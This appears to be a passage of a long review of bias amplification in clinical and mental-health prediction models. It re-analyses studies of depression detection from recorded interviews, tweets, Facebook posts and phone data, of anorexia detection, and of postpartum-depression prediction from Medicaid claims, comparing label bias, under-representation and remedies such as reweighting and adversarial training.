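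To test the explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained a separate model for each form of the syndrome on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and applied the models to the untested patients in the first dataset. The models for three types of heart attack had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71. The model for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

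The results fit the explanation well, except that the model for one of the three types of heart attack ranked untested patients correctly even though that type can also occur with a normal ECG. Cardiac events are also an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis. Doctors may have spared some very ill patients an invasive test, and those patients could have had both abnormal ECGs and a high risk of dying from something else.

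The study compares tested and untested patients, and the ranking fails among the untested. If doctors tested one group less readily, more of that group would be untested, so the failure would affect it more. The usual correction gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In simulations, this did not prevent the reversal when the weights depended only on the model's inputs. The correction worked when the weights also reflected doctors' other reasons for testing, but developers seldom know all of those reasons.

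### Label bias compared with under-representation

Ceccon and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison between faulty labels and missing patients. Five of their datasets are non-medical, covering income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), local crime rates (Crime), employment (Folktables) and credit (German). The two medical datasets are the NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin images.

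The table compares the share of positive cases the model found in the advantaged group with the share it found in the disadvantaged group. It gives the gap in percentage points for each version of the training data. A larger number is worse for the group named, and "relabelled" means changed from positive to negative.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group deleted | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
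|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Adult, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, ethnic minorities | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, ethnic minorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |

In both medical datasets, mislabelling a fifth of the group's positive cases did more harm than deleting the whole group. A model trained without women can still learn from men what disease looks like, but if women are included with wrong labels, it can learn a separate and worse rule for them, as in the simulated under-diagnosis on scans.

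That requires the model to recognise the group. A classifier could identify sex from the NIH images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but identified ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68 in Folktables, where even relabelling every positive case had no significant effect. Label bias also did less harm in the Adult data when the researchers removed the features most closely related to sex.

Under-representation can still be harmful despite these results. In the NIH data, deleting women significantly widened the gap, consistent with Larrazabal and colleagues' finding that models trained only on men did worse on women. The researchers also changed labels at random, whereas doctors probably miss mild or unusual cases more often.

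Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. This is much less certain, because in seven of the eight comparisons, leaving the group out changed the gap by no more than the variation between training runs.

### Biased labels in training and in audits

In Parikh and colleagues' study of breast tumours, the faulty labels came from another model. That model's tumour outlines met the researchers' standard for high quality only about 70% as often for women aged 40 or under as for those aged 55 or over. The researchers trained one model on expert outlines and another on the machine-made ones, then judged both against the expert ones.

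Training on the machine-made outlines widened the gap between the best- and worst-served age groups from 0.040 to 0.066, on a scale where 1 is perfect overlap. Average scores fell for every age group, but most for the youngest, from 0.730 to 0.680. Scores varied widely within each group, so it is uncertain exactly how much the gap widened.

Label quality does not explain the whole gap, because a gap also appeared with expert labels. Tumours in the youngest group were larger and more varied, and giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed the result.

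The researchers also replaced some expert outlines with machine-made ones for one age group at a time, and concluded that this had no meaningful effect. But they replaced only outlines where the machine had closely matched the expert, so the experiment was a weak test of label bias. The gap also rose to 0.057 when they replaced outlines for the oldest group, which doesn't fit their claim that the gap was stable.

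Auditing the tumour model, which was trained on expert outlines, against machine-made outlines exaggerated its age gap, whereas auditing the care-management software against cost hid the gap in illness. The difference probably depends on whether the model has learned the same errors as the labels used to judge it. The care-management software was trained on cost, so its predictions agreed with the flawed labels. The tumour model was trained on expert outlines, so it scored worse wherever the machine-made outlines were wrong, which was most often in younger women.

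## Detecting depression from recorded interviews

Recorded interviews provide the clearest measured case of bias amplification in mental health. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models to detect depression from voices. Both models predicted a larger gap in depression between women and men than the training labels contained. The evidence comes from only 47 test participants, though, and the labels are based on questionnaire scores rather than doctors' diagnoses.

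### The interviews and the questionnaire

*The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the collection from which the recordings come. In the part called DAIC-WOZ, after the Wizard of Oz, participants talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. *DAIC-WOZ Database*, the official page at the University of Southern California (USC ICT), lists 189 sessions of 7 to 33 minutes.

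An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, divided them into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. Software controlled Ellie without human help in some of these interviews, including every interview in the test set, according to USC ICT's manual, *E-DAIC Depression Database*. Many researchers use these recordings. Of ten studies listed in a table in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, five used DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC or both.

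The depression label comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire with eight questions, each scored from 0 to 3. People who score 10 or more out of 24, the usual cut-off for moderate depression, are labelled depressed. The label depends on what people report about themselves, so someone who understates their symptoms may be mislabelled.

### More flags for women than the labels justify

Hu and colleagues trained their models on 142 interviews. In this training set, 24 of the 63 women (38%) and 19 of the 79 men (24%) had a depression label, so the rate for women was 1.58 times the rate for men. In the test set, the rates were almost equal, at 7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men.

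One model, STA, analyses short overlapping stretches of audio, while the other, NetVLAD, analyses the recording question by question. Both also received the participant's sex as an input. STA flagged women as depressed 2.64 times as often as men, and NetVLAD did so 1.92 times as often.

The following counts are the only ones that fit these ratios and the other scores that Hu and colleagues published. STA flagged 11 women and 4 men as depressed. It found 5 of the 7 depressed women but only 2 of the 7 depressed men, and wrongly flagged 6 women and 2 men. NetVLAD flagged 10 women and 5 men. The gap between the shares of women and men classed as depressed was 14 percentage points in the training labels, 28 in STA's predictions and 20 in NetVLAD's.

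An audit that compared only accuracy would have missed this. STA's accuracy was similar for women (67%) and men (70%) because its false alarms among women roughly balanced its missed cases among men.

The directional metric could also mislead an auditor here. It gives STA an amplification of 0.07 when the training labels are the baseline, but −0.15 when the test labels are, which suggests that the model reduced a difference. Depression was very slightly more common among the men in the test set, so the metric links depression to men and scores the extra flags for women as a correction.

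Applying a threshold to uncertain risks can widen the ratio between women's and men's flag rates. But fewer than half of the women had a depression label, so thresholding alone should have lowered their flag rate below 38%. STA flagged 46% of them, which suggests another cause or chance.

Chance could plausibly explain these gaps. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between STA's flag rates for women and men, and about 0.21 for NetVLAD's. It would be even harder to show that either gap exceeds the gap in the training labels. The two models' results don't independently confirm each other, because Hu and colleagues tested both on the same 47 people.

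### How a voice reveals a speaker's sex

Women and men differ on average in vocal fold size and vocal tract length, which affect pitch and formants, the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. Some of these qualities also change with depression. Ringeval and colleagues mention lower pitch, a narrower pitch range and slower speech.

In *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) measured this overlap in 107 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They calculated 88 acoustic features and ranked them by how well they distinguished depressed participants from the others. Eleven of the top 20 also differed significantly between women and men. The top five (four measures of pitch and one of a formant) were all among the 20 that best distinguished the sexes.

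A larger share of the women than of the men were labelled depressed, so the depressed group had a larger share of high voices. A model could therefore learn the shortcut of treating a high voice as a sign of depression, even though depression tends to lower a person's pitch. It would then flag too many healthy women and miss depressed men. Sex is also probably much easier to recognise from a voice than depression is, and Hall and colleagues found the most amplification under that condition.

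### Discarding recordings to balance the data

One remedy is sub-sampling, or discarding recordings until every combination of sex and label is equally common. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, tried it on the official training set of 107 interviews. They kept 14 interviews from each of the four combinations, because the smallest, depressed men, had only 14. They then tested the models on 35 other people.

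Bailey and Plumbley's first model used a mel-spectrogram, a picture of how the energy at different frequencies changes over time. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. After balancing, the average F1 score fell from 0.627 to 0.539. It fell from 0.619 to 0.397 for depressed women but barely changed for depressed men, from 0.279 to 0.264. They concluded that the model may have been relying on the speaker's sex, and that its original score overstated how well it detected depression.

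Less training data could also have lowered the score, but that is probably not the main reason. The original method already discarded non-depressed recordings until they matched the number of depressed ones, so balancing the sexes removed few additional recordings. A stronger objection is that 7 of the 19 women and 5 of the 16 men in the validation set were depressed, so a model could not have gained much by guessing from sex. With only 35 people and no reported margin of error, some of the fall may be due to chance.

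Models that used the raw sound wave were less sensitive to balancing. Their average F1 scores changed by −4.8% to +3.4%, and their scores for depressed men rose in all four versions. Bailey and Plumbley suggest that a mel-spectrogram emphasises pitch and other cues to sex. But a raw recording also contains those cues, so another model might still learn them. They also did not report how often the models flagged each sex, so their results are only indirect evidence of amplification.

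Hu and colleagues later sub-sampled their larger training set, keeping 19 interviews from each combination and discarding 66 of the 142. STA then flagged seven women and seven men, and NetVLAD flagged seven women and eight men.

### Mixing features and subtracting the effect of sex

Feature mixing creates artificial participants by taking a randomly weighted average of the features of two real ones with the same sex and label, such as two depressed men. This makes scarce combinations of sex and label more common without discarding interviews, but the artificial examples can only recombine the voices already in the data.

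Hu and colleagues' own remedy, counterfactual inference, leaves the training data unchanged. It estimates what the model would predict using a person's sex but no information from the recording, then subtracts that estimate from the ordinary prediction.

The method needs two models and a learned constant. One model receives only the person's sex and produces a score, G. The other receives both the recording and the person's sex and produces a score, F. The constant, ε, replaces F when there is no recording. The corrected score is

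$$\text{corrected score}=\log\sigma(G+F)-\log\sigma(G+\varepsilon)$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The method adds the sex-only score to the full model's score and applies σ to the sum. It then repeats this with the constant in place of the full model's score, and subtracts the second result from the first. It calculates this corrected score for both "depressed" and "not depressed" and compares the two.

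The sex-only score G may not cancel exactly, because the method applies log σ to G + F and G + ε before subtracting the second from the first. Log σ rises steeply for low scores and flattens for high ones, so the same G can affect the two terms differently, and the correction may be too small or too large. The full model also receives the person's sex and may still use it to calculate F.

The table shows results for the 47 test participants, with counts calculated from the published scores. The ratio is the rate at which the model flagged women divided by the rate at which it flagged men.

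| Model and remedy | Women flagged (of 24) | Men flagged (of 23) | Ratio | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, no remedy | 11 | 4 | 2.64 | 5 | 2 | 68% |
| STA, sub-sampling | 7 | 7 | 0.96 | 3 | 3 | 66% |
| STA, feature mixing | 10 | 7 | 1.37 | 5 | 3 | 68% |
| STA, counterfactual | 6 | 8 | 0.72 | 3 | 4 | 70% |
| NetVLAD, no remedy | 10 | 5 | 1.92 | 6 | 4 | 81% |
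| NetVLAD, sub-sampling | 7 | 8 | 0.84 | 4 | 5 | 77% |
| NetVLAD, feature mixing | 10 | 7 | 1.37 | 6 | 5 | 81% |
| NetVLAD, counterfactual | 7 | 9 | 0.75 | 5 | 6 | 83% |

Sub-sampling came closest to equal flag rates, but with it STA made one more mistake and NetVLAD made two more. Each model also detected two fewer depressed women.

Hu and colleagues argue that their counterfactual method gives the best balance, and it did have the highest accuracy and the smallest accuracy gap between the sexes. But it overcorrected the difference in flag rates. With this method, STA flagged men 1.39 times as often as women, and NetVLAD flagged them 1.34 times as often. Feature mixing produced a disparity of about the same size, but it flagged women more often.

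The test set is too small to rank the remedies. With the counterfactual method, each model classified one more person correctly. If the method had led STA to flag one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have been 0.96 instead of 0.72. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because all three remedies reduced the ratio in both models, as one would expect if the original models had been relying on sex.

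### Training a model to ignore sex

Adversarial training is meant to remove information about sex from a model's internal features. The model has a second output that predicts the speaker's sex. Training adjusts the features that both outputs use so that the model predicts depression more accurately and sex less accurately.

Yang and colleagues used a version of this method on DAIC-WOZ. Before they applied it, their model was almost useless, flagging only 1 of 44 women and 1 of 63 men. They got the best compromise between accuracy and fairness by applying the method to the ten features most closely related to depression. Balanced accuracy was then 65% for women and 63% for men. This measure is the average of the share of depressed people the model found and the share of other people it correctly cleared.

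The published test statistics imply that this model flagged 14 women and 20 men, or 32% of each sex. But 39% of the women and 22% of the men had a depression label, so the method removed the difference in the labels from the predictions, along with any exaggeration of it. With all 88 features, the model flagged 48% of women and 57% of men. Some of the over-flagging may have occurred because one flagged utterance was enough to classify a participant as depressed.

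In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to three large speech models, using clips of about ten seconds from E-DAIC. They report that this training raised the average F1 score by up to 13.29 percentage points and remarkably reduced the gap between the sexes. Their results for each sex do not support the second claim. The gap between women's and men's F1 scores for detecting depression shrank only from 39.6 to 38.2 points for wav2vec 2.0 and from 15.5 to 15.0 for HuBERT, and it grew from 9.0 to 11.7 for WavLM.

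The results are also inconsistent. After adversarial training, HuBERT's F1 score for detecting depression was 58.2% for both sexes combined, but 48.6% for women and 33.7% for men. A combined F1 score must lie between the scores for the two groups, so these figures cannot all come from the same predictions. WavLM's results have the same problem. The largest reported improvement, 13.29 points, was for HuBERT and depends on its combined score.

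Even correct F1 scores would be a poor measure of sex bias in this test set. Depressed speakers supplied 74% of the women's clips but 19% of the men's. A model that flagged every clip would have an F1 score of 85% for women and 32% for men, even though it treated both sexes identically. Kim and colleagues did not report flag rates, so we can't tell from their study whether adversarial training reduced amplification.

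### Other shortcuts in the recordings

Sex is one of several possible shortcuts in these interviews. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026) describe earlier evidence that models can exploit the interviewer's questions instead of the participant's answers. They also warn about speaker leakage, in which recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test data. A model can then recognise the speaker and recall that person's label, which may explain some reported accuracies above 90%.

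Estevez and colleagues kept each participant in only one set and compared models that used participants' voices with models that used Ellie's. Their best model used 15 features and was 82% accurate. The most important feature was how long participants took to respond.

This model did better for men. For men, it made 40% as many errors as would be expected from always predicting the more common label, compared with 64% for women. The test included only 54 people, and the figures don't measure how often the model flagged each sex. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every depression detector works better for women.

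### Transcripts instead of voices

Transcripts remove pitch, but women and men may still differ in vocabulary, grammar and turn-taking. In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) compared two models on DAIC-WOZ transcripts. Mental-RoBERTa is a fairly small neural network already trained on text about mental health, which they trained further on the interviews. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose large language model, instructions and one, three or five labelled examples.

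Mental-RoBERTa identified 53% of the depressed women and 39% of the depressed men. Judging from the published scores, it flagged about 20% of all women and 12% of all men as depressed, compared with 27% and 19% who were labelled depressed in the researchers' data. The model therefore reproduced the eight-point gap between women and men, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rose from about 1.4 in the labels to 1.7 in the predictions.

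The researchers then trained Mental-RoBERTa to minimise the error for whichever group had the highest error. It correctly identified 82% of the depressed women and 73% of the depressed men. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers had also cut the data to 19 people for each combination of sex and label. The new scores are consistent with a test set in which about half of each sex were depressed. A second method, which penalised differences in error between groups, narrowed the gap further but left the model only slightly better than chance.

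GPT-4o-mini, given one example, found 81% of the depressed women and 74% of the depressed men. The researchers conclude that it was less biased than Mental-RoBERTa, but their fairness measure counts only missed cases. When GPT-4o-mini flagged a woman as depressed, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 38% for a man. Its scores imply that, among people who were not depressed, it wrongly flagged about 36% of the men and 23% of the women.

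Overall, GPT-4o-mini flagged roughly 45% of each sex as depressed, although depression labels were more common among women. Its predictions therefore differed less by sex than the labels did, mainly because of false positives among men.

Adding an instruction to treat people equally regardless of sex, race and other characteristics did little to change this. Given that instruction and three examples, GPT-4o-mini identified 76% of depressed people of each sex, which meets the researchers' standard, but nearly two thirds of the men it flagged were not depressed.

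The data also limit what this study can establish. Junias and colleagues count 42 depressed participants in DAIC-WOZ, but Hu and colleagues' tables contain 57, so the two studies' results are hard to compare. Only three of the depressed participants were Hispanic, and Mental-RoBERTa initially classified none of them as depressed.

### Whether depression is really more common in women

The right ratio of flags depends partly on whether women are really depressed more often than men. Yang and colleagues cite a review of worldwide studies in which 5.8% of women and 3.5% of men had major depression during a year. They also cite analyses of representative US samples, in which women's odds of a diagnosis were 1.95 times men's and their average symptom scores were 0.27 standard deviations higher.

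That small difference in average symptoms can produce a large difference in diagnoses. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve of the same width in each sex, and 3.5% of men exceed the cut-off for depression. If women's average is 0.27 standard deviations higher, about 6% of women would exceed it, close to the rate in the worldwide review. The recorded gap could therefore arise even if doctors applied the same standards to women and men.

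This calculation doesn't show whether women and men report the same symptoms in the same way. Hu and colleagues cite a hypothesis that men are under-diagnosed because they report symptoms differently. If men understate their symptoms on questionnaires, part of the measured difference comes from the questionnaire. Yang and colleagues mention possible causes of a real difference, including hormonal changes and greater sensitivity to personal relationships among women.

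Help-seeking is a weaker explanation for these data. Women may be more likely to ask a doctor for help, which would raise their rate of depression in medical records. But every DAIC-WOZ participant answered the PHQ-8, whether or not they had sought treatment, so help-seeking could have affected the labels only by influencing who took part. Representative surveys also include people who have never sought treatment, and help-seeking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between women and men in those results.

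The difference in depression rates between women and men is most plausibly partly real and partly a result of how depression is measured, but these sources do not show how large each part is. DAIC-WOZ cannot resolve the question either, because Yang and colleagues found that the difference in their 107 interviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). A model can learn such a difference even if it arose by chance.

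Each explanation implies a different target:

- **The difference is real:** A model should reproduce it. In a clinic with the same rates as Hu and colleagues' training set, women should receive about 1.58 times as many flags per person as men. Equal flag rates would mean missing more depressed women or wrongly flagging more men.
- **The difference comes from reporting:** Men's labels are then biased, so a model should not simply match them. Equal flag rates would be appropriate if the true rates were equal. Developers would need better labels, perhaps from clinical interviews, to find out which men the questionnaire had missed.
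- **Both are true:** The target lies between equality and the recorded ratio. For example, if the PHQ-8 missed a fifth of depressed men but no depressed women, the true rate among men in the training set would be 30% instead of 24%. The correct ratio would then be 1.27.

None of these explanations supports flagging women 2.64 or 1.92 times as often as men. That would require the questionnaire to miss more depressed women than men, whereas the usual concern is that it misses more depressed men. In Hu and colleagues' test set, where recorded rates of depression were almost equal, a model that matched the labels would flag women 0.96 times as often as men.

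## Detecting eating disorders and depression from posts and phone data

Social-media posts and phone records let researchers look for mental illness without interviewing anyone. Studies of these data usually report a model's accuracy for each group but not how often it flags each group, so they are better evidence about unequal accuracy than about amplification. They also show that a model is not always least accurate for the group with the fewest examples.

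### Anorexia in Spanish-language tweets

Solans Noguero, Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Bias When Using Artificial Intelligence to Assess Anorexia Nervosa*, found that anorexia detection worked less well for women than for men. This is unexpected because anorexia affects more women than men, and men are under-represented in research on it, as *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* (2025) notes. The 2023 study used data from 177 Twitter users labelled as having anorexia, 127 of them women, and 326 other users, 157 of them women.

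Ramírez-Cifuentes, Freire and colleagues (2021) produced the labels for *Characterization of Anorexia Nervosa on Social Media*. They searched Spanish tweets for phrases such as "my anorexia" and "lose weight", then asked three psychologists and two psychiatrists to read a sample of each user's tweets. At least three of the five had to agree on a label. The comparison group included randomly chosen users and accounts that used these phrases without showing signs of illness, such as those of psychologists and news outlets. The clinicians never met the users, and software estimated each user's sex.

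Solans Noguero and colleagues trained several types of model on features such as pronouns, emotional words, food vocabulary and posting times. Every model was less accurate for women. For their main model, they report false-negative rates of 13.6% for women and 1.2% for men, but the abstract lists them as 8.2% and 0.5%.

These rates are probably mislabelled. If the main model had missed only 1.2% of the men with anorexia, its published accuracy for men would imply an F1 score of at most 0.90, but the published score is 0.968. The scores agree to within 0.003 if the "false negatives" are healthy people whom the model wrongly flagged and "accuracy" is the share of users classified correctly. The mislabelling could have happened if the software treated "healthy" as the positive result. The table gives the error rates under this interpretation.

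| Model | Women with anorexia missed | Men with anorexia missed | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 19% | 14% | 1% |
| Features ranked within each sex | 27% | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| Reweighting | 32% | 16% | 11% | 4% |

The original model still did worse on women in both missed cases and false alarms. The difference in missed cases is much smaller than the published one and could be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms is too large for that. The model showed no amplification, flagging about 39% of women and 19% of men, compared with 45% and 23% who had the label.

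Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that women are more often dissatisfied with their bodies, so they talk about food and diets whether or not they are ill, while healthy men rarely do. These words would then distinguish ill men from healthy men much better than ill women from healthy women, which would explain both kinds of error.

The models' most useful features partly support this explanation. First-person singular pronouns and the share of tweets about anorexia ranked highest for both sexes. Words about food and meals were among the top ten features for men but not for women, whose list included words about work, feelings, exercise and trust. However, the rankings reflect how much each feature helped the models overall and do not show which ones caused particular errors.

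The data may also have made women harder to classify. Four of the five clinicians agreed with the final labels less often for women than for men, so the women's labels may contain more mistakes. The healthy women would also look more like patients than the healthy men if they had more often been included in the dataset for using phrases about anorexia.

Detection worked better for men than for women in this study, so a scarcity of male cases does not explain the results. Cho (2026), however, says in the review *Sex and gender in digital mental health* that detection failed in men because there were too few cases to learn from. Training a separate model for each sex widened the gap, and one neural network was then 91.3% accurate for men and 84.4% for women. Men's posts had evidently helped the shared model classify women, although each separate model also had less data.

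None of the remedies removed the gap. Reweighting gives less weight to unusually common combinations of sex and label, in this case ill women and healthy men, so it should lead a model to flag fewer women and more men. On the corrected reading, it did this and widened the gap in missed cases. The published reading would mean that reweighting had the opposite of its intended effect.

### Twitter users with a declared diagnosis of depression

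Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021) examined race as well as sex in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*. They used two Twitter datasets, CLPsych with 950 users and Multitask with 2,800. Half of the users in each had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression.

Women and white people were over-represented in both datasets, even allowing for differences in depression rates. The CLPsych training set contained no Hispanic men. Aguirre and colleagues combined Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one category, people of colour, because the groups were so small.

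The classifier trained on CLPsych did worst on women of colour, with an F1 score of 0.41 compared with 0.77 for white women. The one trained on Multitask did best on women of colour and worst on men of colour. The researchers then changed the mix of users in Multitask, either to match national depression rates or to give each group equal numbers:

| F1 score | All users | Matched to national rates | Equal numbers |
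|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Equal numbers narrowed the gap between white men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, but almost entirely by making the model worse for white men, which is known as levelling down. Matching the national rates helped men of colour more, though every other group lost accuracy. Both versions left out some users, so some of the losses may come from less training data.

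In CLPsych, error rates stayed higher for people of colour even when the researchers trained on the same number of users from each group. Once the researchers had included everyone from the smaller groups, adding people from other groups still improved results for the smaller ones. Some signs of depression must therefore be common to several groups.

Earlier research had found that depressed people use more first-person pronouns, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in the CLPsych dataset or men of colour in the Multitask dataset. The classifiers also tended to do worse on groups in which this and similar signs were weaker.

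These results are suggestive but unstable, as the reversal for women of colour shows. F1 scores also depend on how many members of a group have the label. Software inferred each user's race and sex from the words in their tweets, and the researchers kept only the users it was most confident about. This excluded people whose language was less typical of their group, even though the study was about differences in language.

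### Depression in the posts of Black and white Facebook users

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) avoided several of these problems in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. Their participants reported their own race, shared their Facebook posts and completed the PHQ-9, which adds one question to the questionnaire used for the recorded interviews. The researchers selected 434 Black and 434 white people with the same mix of ages and sexes. The groups had also written similar amounts, with a median of about 12,600 words for Black participants and 14,300 for white.

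White participants with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more than white participants overall, but their use did not rise with depression. Use varied about as much among Black participants as among white participants, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. Five groups of negative-emotion words, on themes such as worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were also related to depression only in white participants.

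The researchers then trained one model on white participants and another on Black participants, and tested each on people from both groups whose posts it had not seen. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
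| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

This design separates a shortage of data from a difference in how depression appears in posts. Even with training on Black participants alone, the correlation for them stayed at 0.13, so the predictions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in severity. It should have risen close to 0.39 if the only problem were that the training data included too few Black people or that the models learned rules that suit white people. A second set of models, which used word representations from the language model BERT, showed the same pattern.

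In the published letter *Large language models for depression prediction*, Wang (2024) asks why a model trained on Black participants would do better on white ones, since models normally work best on the kind of people they learned from. The difference between 0.20 and 0.13 may be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant with groups of this size. But it could also be real. If a model used a single word whose frequency correlated at 0.4 with depression in white people and 0.13 in Black people, its predictions would have those same correlations whichever group it had learned from, as long as it had learned the right direction.

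Wang's other, stronger objection is that Rai and colleagues were premature in suggesting that depression may not appear in the language of Black people, because they did not adapt BERT itself to the task or try larger models. The results show that the features they tested carry little information about depression in Black participants' posts, but the posts may contain signs of depression that those features miss.

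De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that the setting may matter too, because Facebook posts are public and Black people may have particular reasons to discuss mental illness only in private. Guntuku, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the exact reason was unknown but could include differences in how people use social media and how much they disclose there.

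Label bias is a less likely explanation. If the questionnaire measured depression poorly in Black people, no feature would predict its scores well. In their supplementary material, Rai and colleagues cite two studies that found the PHQ-9 works the same way across racial groups. But the finding about language comes mainly from one sample, and *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* (2026) describes it as emerging evidence.

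### Phone records from 34 men and 21 women

*Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms* (Park, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2022) found that models performed worse for the underrepresented group. The models predicted whether a person's score on a mental-health survey was high or low, using phone activity that an app had recorded from 55 people in a ten-week study. The records included how much people called, how varied their contacts were and when they used their phones.

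The best model was 87.2% accurate for men and 71.3% for women. It classified women as being in good mental health 0.68 times as often as men, but this ratio alone doesn't show whether the model amplified bias.

Park and colleagues suspect that the shortage of women caused the gap. They state that all five types of model they tried did worse on women, but in their results one of them, a neural network, was 61.9% accurate for women and 58.7% for men. The gap is also less certain than their p-value of below 0.001 suggests, because they calculated it by running the models 100 times on the same 55 people. The best model's accuracy corresponds to misclassifying six of the 21 women and four of the 34 men, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for that difference.

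The researchers corrected the model with a disparate impact remover, which was also used to rank features within each sex in the anorexia study. It replaces each raw value with one based on the person's position within their own group, so a woman who makes more calls than 80% of women is treated like a man who makes more calls than 80% of men. The reasoning is that women and men use phones differently, so the same number of calls may not mean the same thing for both.

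After the correction, accuracy was 78.5% for men and 76.8% for women, which reduced the gap from 15.9 points to 1.7. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points for men and rose by 5.5 for women, so more than half of the reduction came from worse predictions for men. The model classified one more woman correctly and three fewer men. Park and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell by only about 1.4 points, but the figures for each sex imply a fall of about 3 points.

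### When the same sign means different things

In these studies, the relationship between a sign and an illness appears to differ between groups, so a single rule fits one group better. Jones and Glocker call this a difference in presentation when it occurs in medical images. The difference can take two forms that need different remedies.

Sometimes women and men differ only in their baseline phone use. Suppose healthy women make 12 calls a day, healthy men make 8, and depression reduces both by 5. A depressed woman then makes 7 calls, almost as many as a healthy man, so a shared cut-off will often miss her. Comparing people with others of the same sex solves this problem because the drop is equally large for both sexes. But it would also hide any real difference in how common depression is between the sexes, since it gives women and men the same distribution of values.

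In other cases, a sign separates ill from healthy people less well in one group. Suppose posts about food make up an average of 20% of what people with anorexia write, 12% of what healthy women write and 2% of what healthy men write, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in each group. If ill and healthy people are equally numerous, the best cut-off for men is 11%, which misclassifies 4% of both ill and healthy men. The best cut-off for women is 16%, which misclassifies 21% of both ill and healthy women. Even a rule designed only for women has more than five times the error rate of the rule for men, because healthy women write about food almost as often as ill women do.

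The Facebook results fit this second form, and so do the anorexia results, if the researchers' explanation is right. That rules out several remedies, at least for models that use the same features:

- **Hiding sex or race from the model:** This forces the model to use one rule for everyone, when the problem is that one rule does not suit everyone.
- **Adding more people from the badly served group:** This helps when a model has seen too few of them to learn their signs. It cannot strengthen signs that are weak, and women were already the larger group in the anorexia data.
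- **Training a separate model for each group:** This would help if the groups had different but equally clear signs. It failed for Black Facebook users and widened the gap in the anorexia study.
- **Reweighting or moving the threshold:** These methods exchange missed cases for false alarms, or one group's errors for another's. They add no information about who is ill.

Information that the models did not have could help. Rai and colleagues suggest tone of voice and speed of speech, and De Freitas suggests private messages and conversations with therapists. Cho recommends recording people's circumstances alongside the sensor data, because a woman who stops travelling far from home may be withdrawing from other people or looking after a child. If no such information is available, a clinic would do better not to screen that group from posts, because a low score would be almost useless for judging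 whether a person was depressed.

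## Predicting postpartum depression and suicide from records and surveys

Insurance claims and medical records cover far more people than interviews or phone studies, but their labels are often less reliable. A diagnosis code appears in a record only if a patient sees a doctor, the doctor recognises the illness, and someone enters the code. The code therefore partly measures access to care, like cost in the care-management software.

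### Postpartum depression in Medicaid claims

In *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), researchers at IBM studied Medicaid records of 573,634 women and girls who gave birth between 2014 and 2018. About 55% were White and 38% were Black. Their models predicted a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression and any use of mental health services after the birth. After adjustment for other risk factors, White mothers had 2.06 times the odds of a diagnosis and 1.37 times the odds of using services.

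These differences probably understate illness in Black mothers, because the training data count a depressed woman as healthy if nobody screened her. In one large Minnesota health system, clinics were less likely to screen Black mothers for postpartum depression than White mothers. Among Medicaid patients in Michigan, Black people with symptoms of depression or anxiety around the time of a birth were less likely to get a diagnosis.

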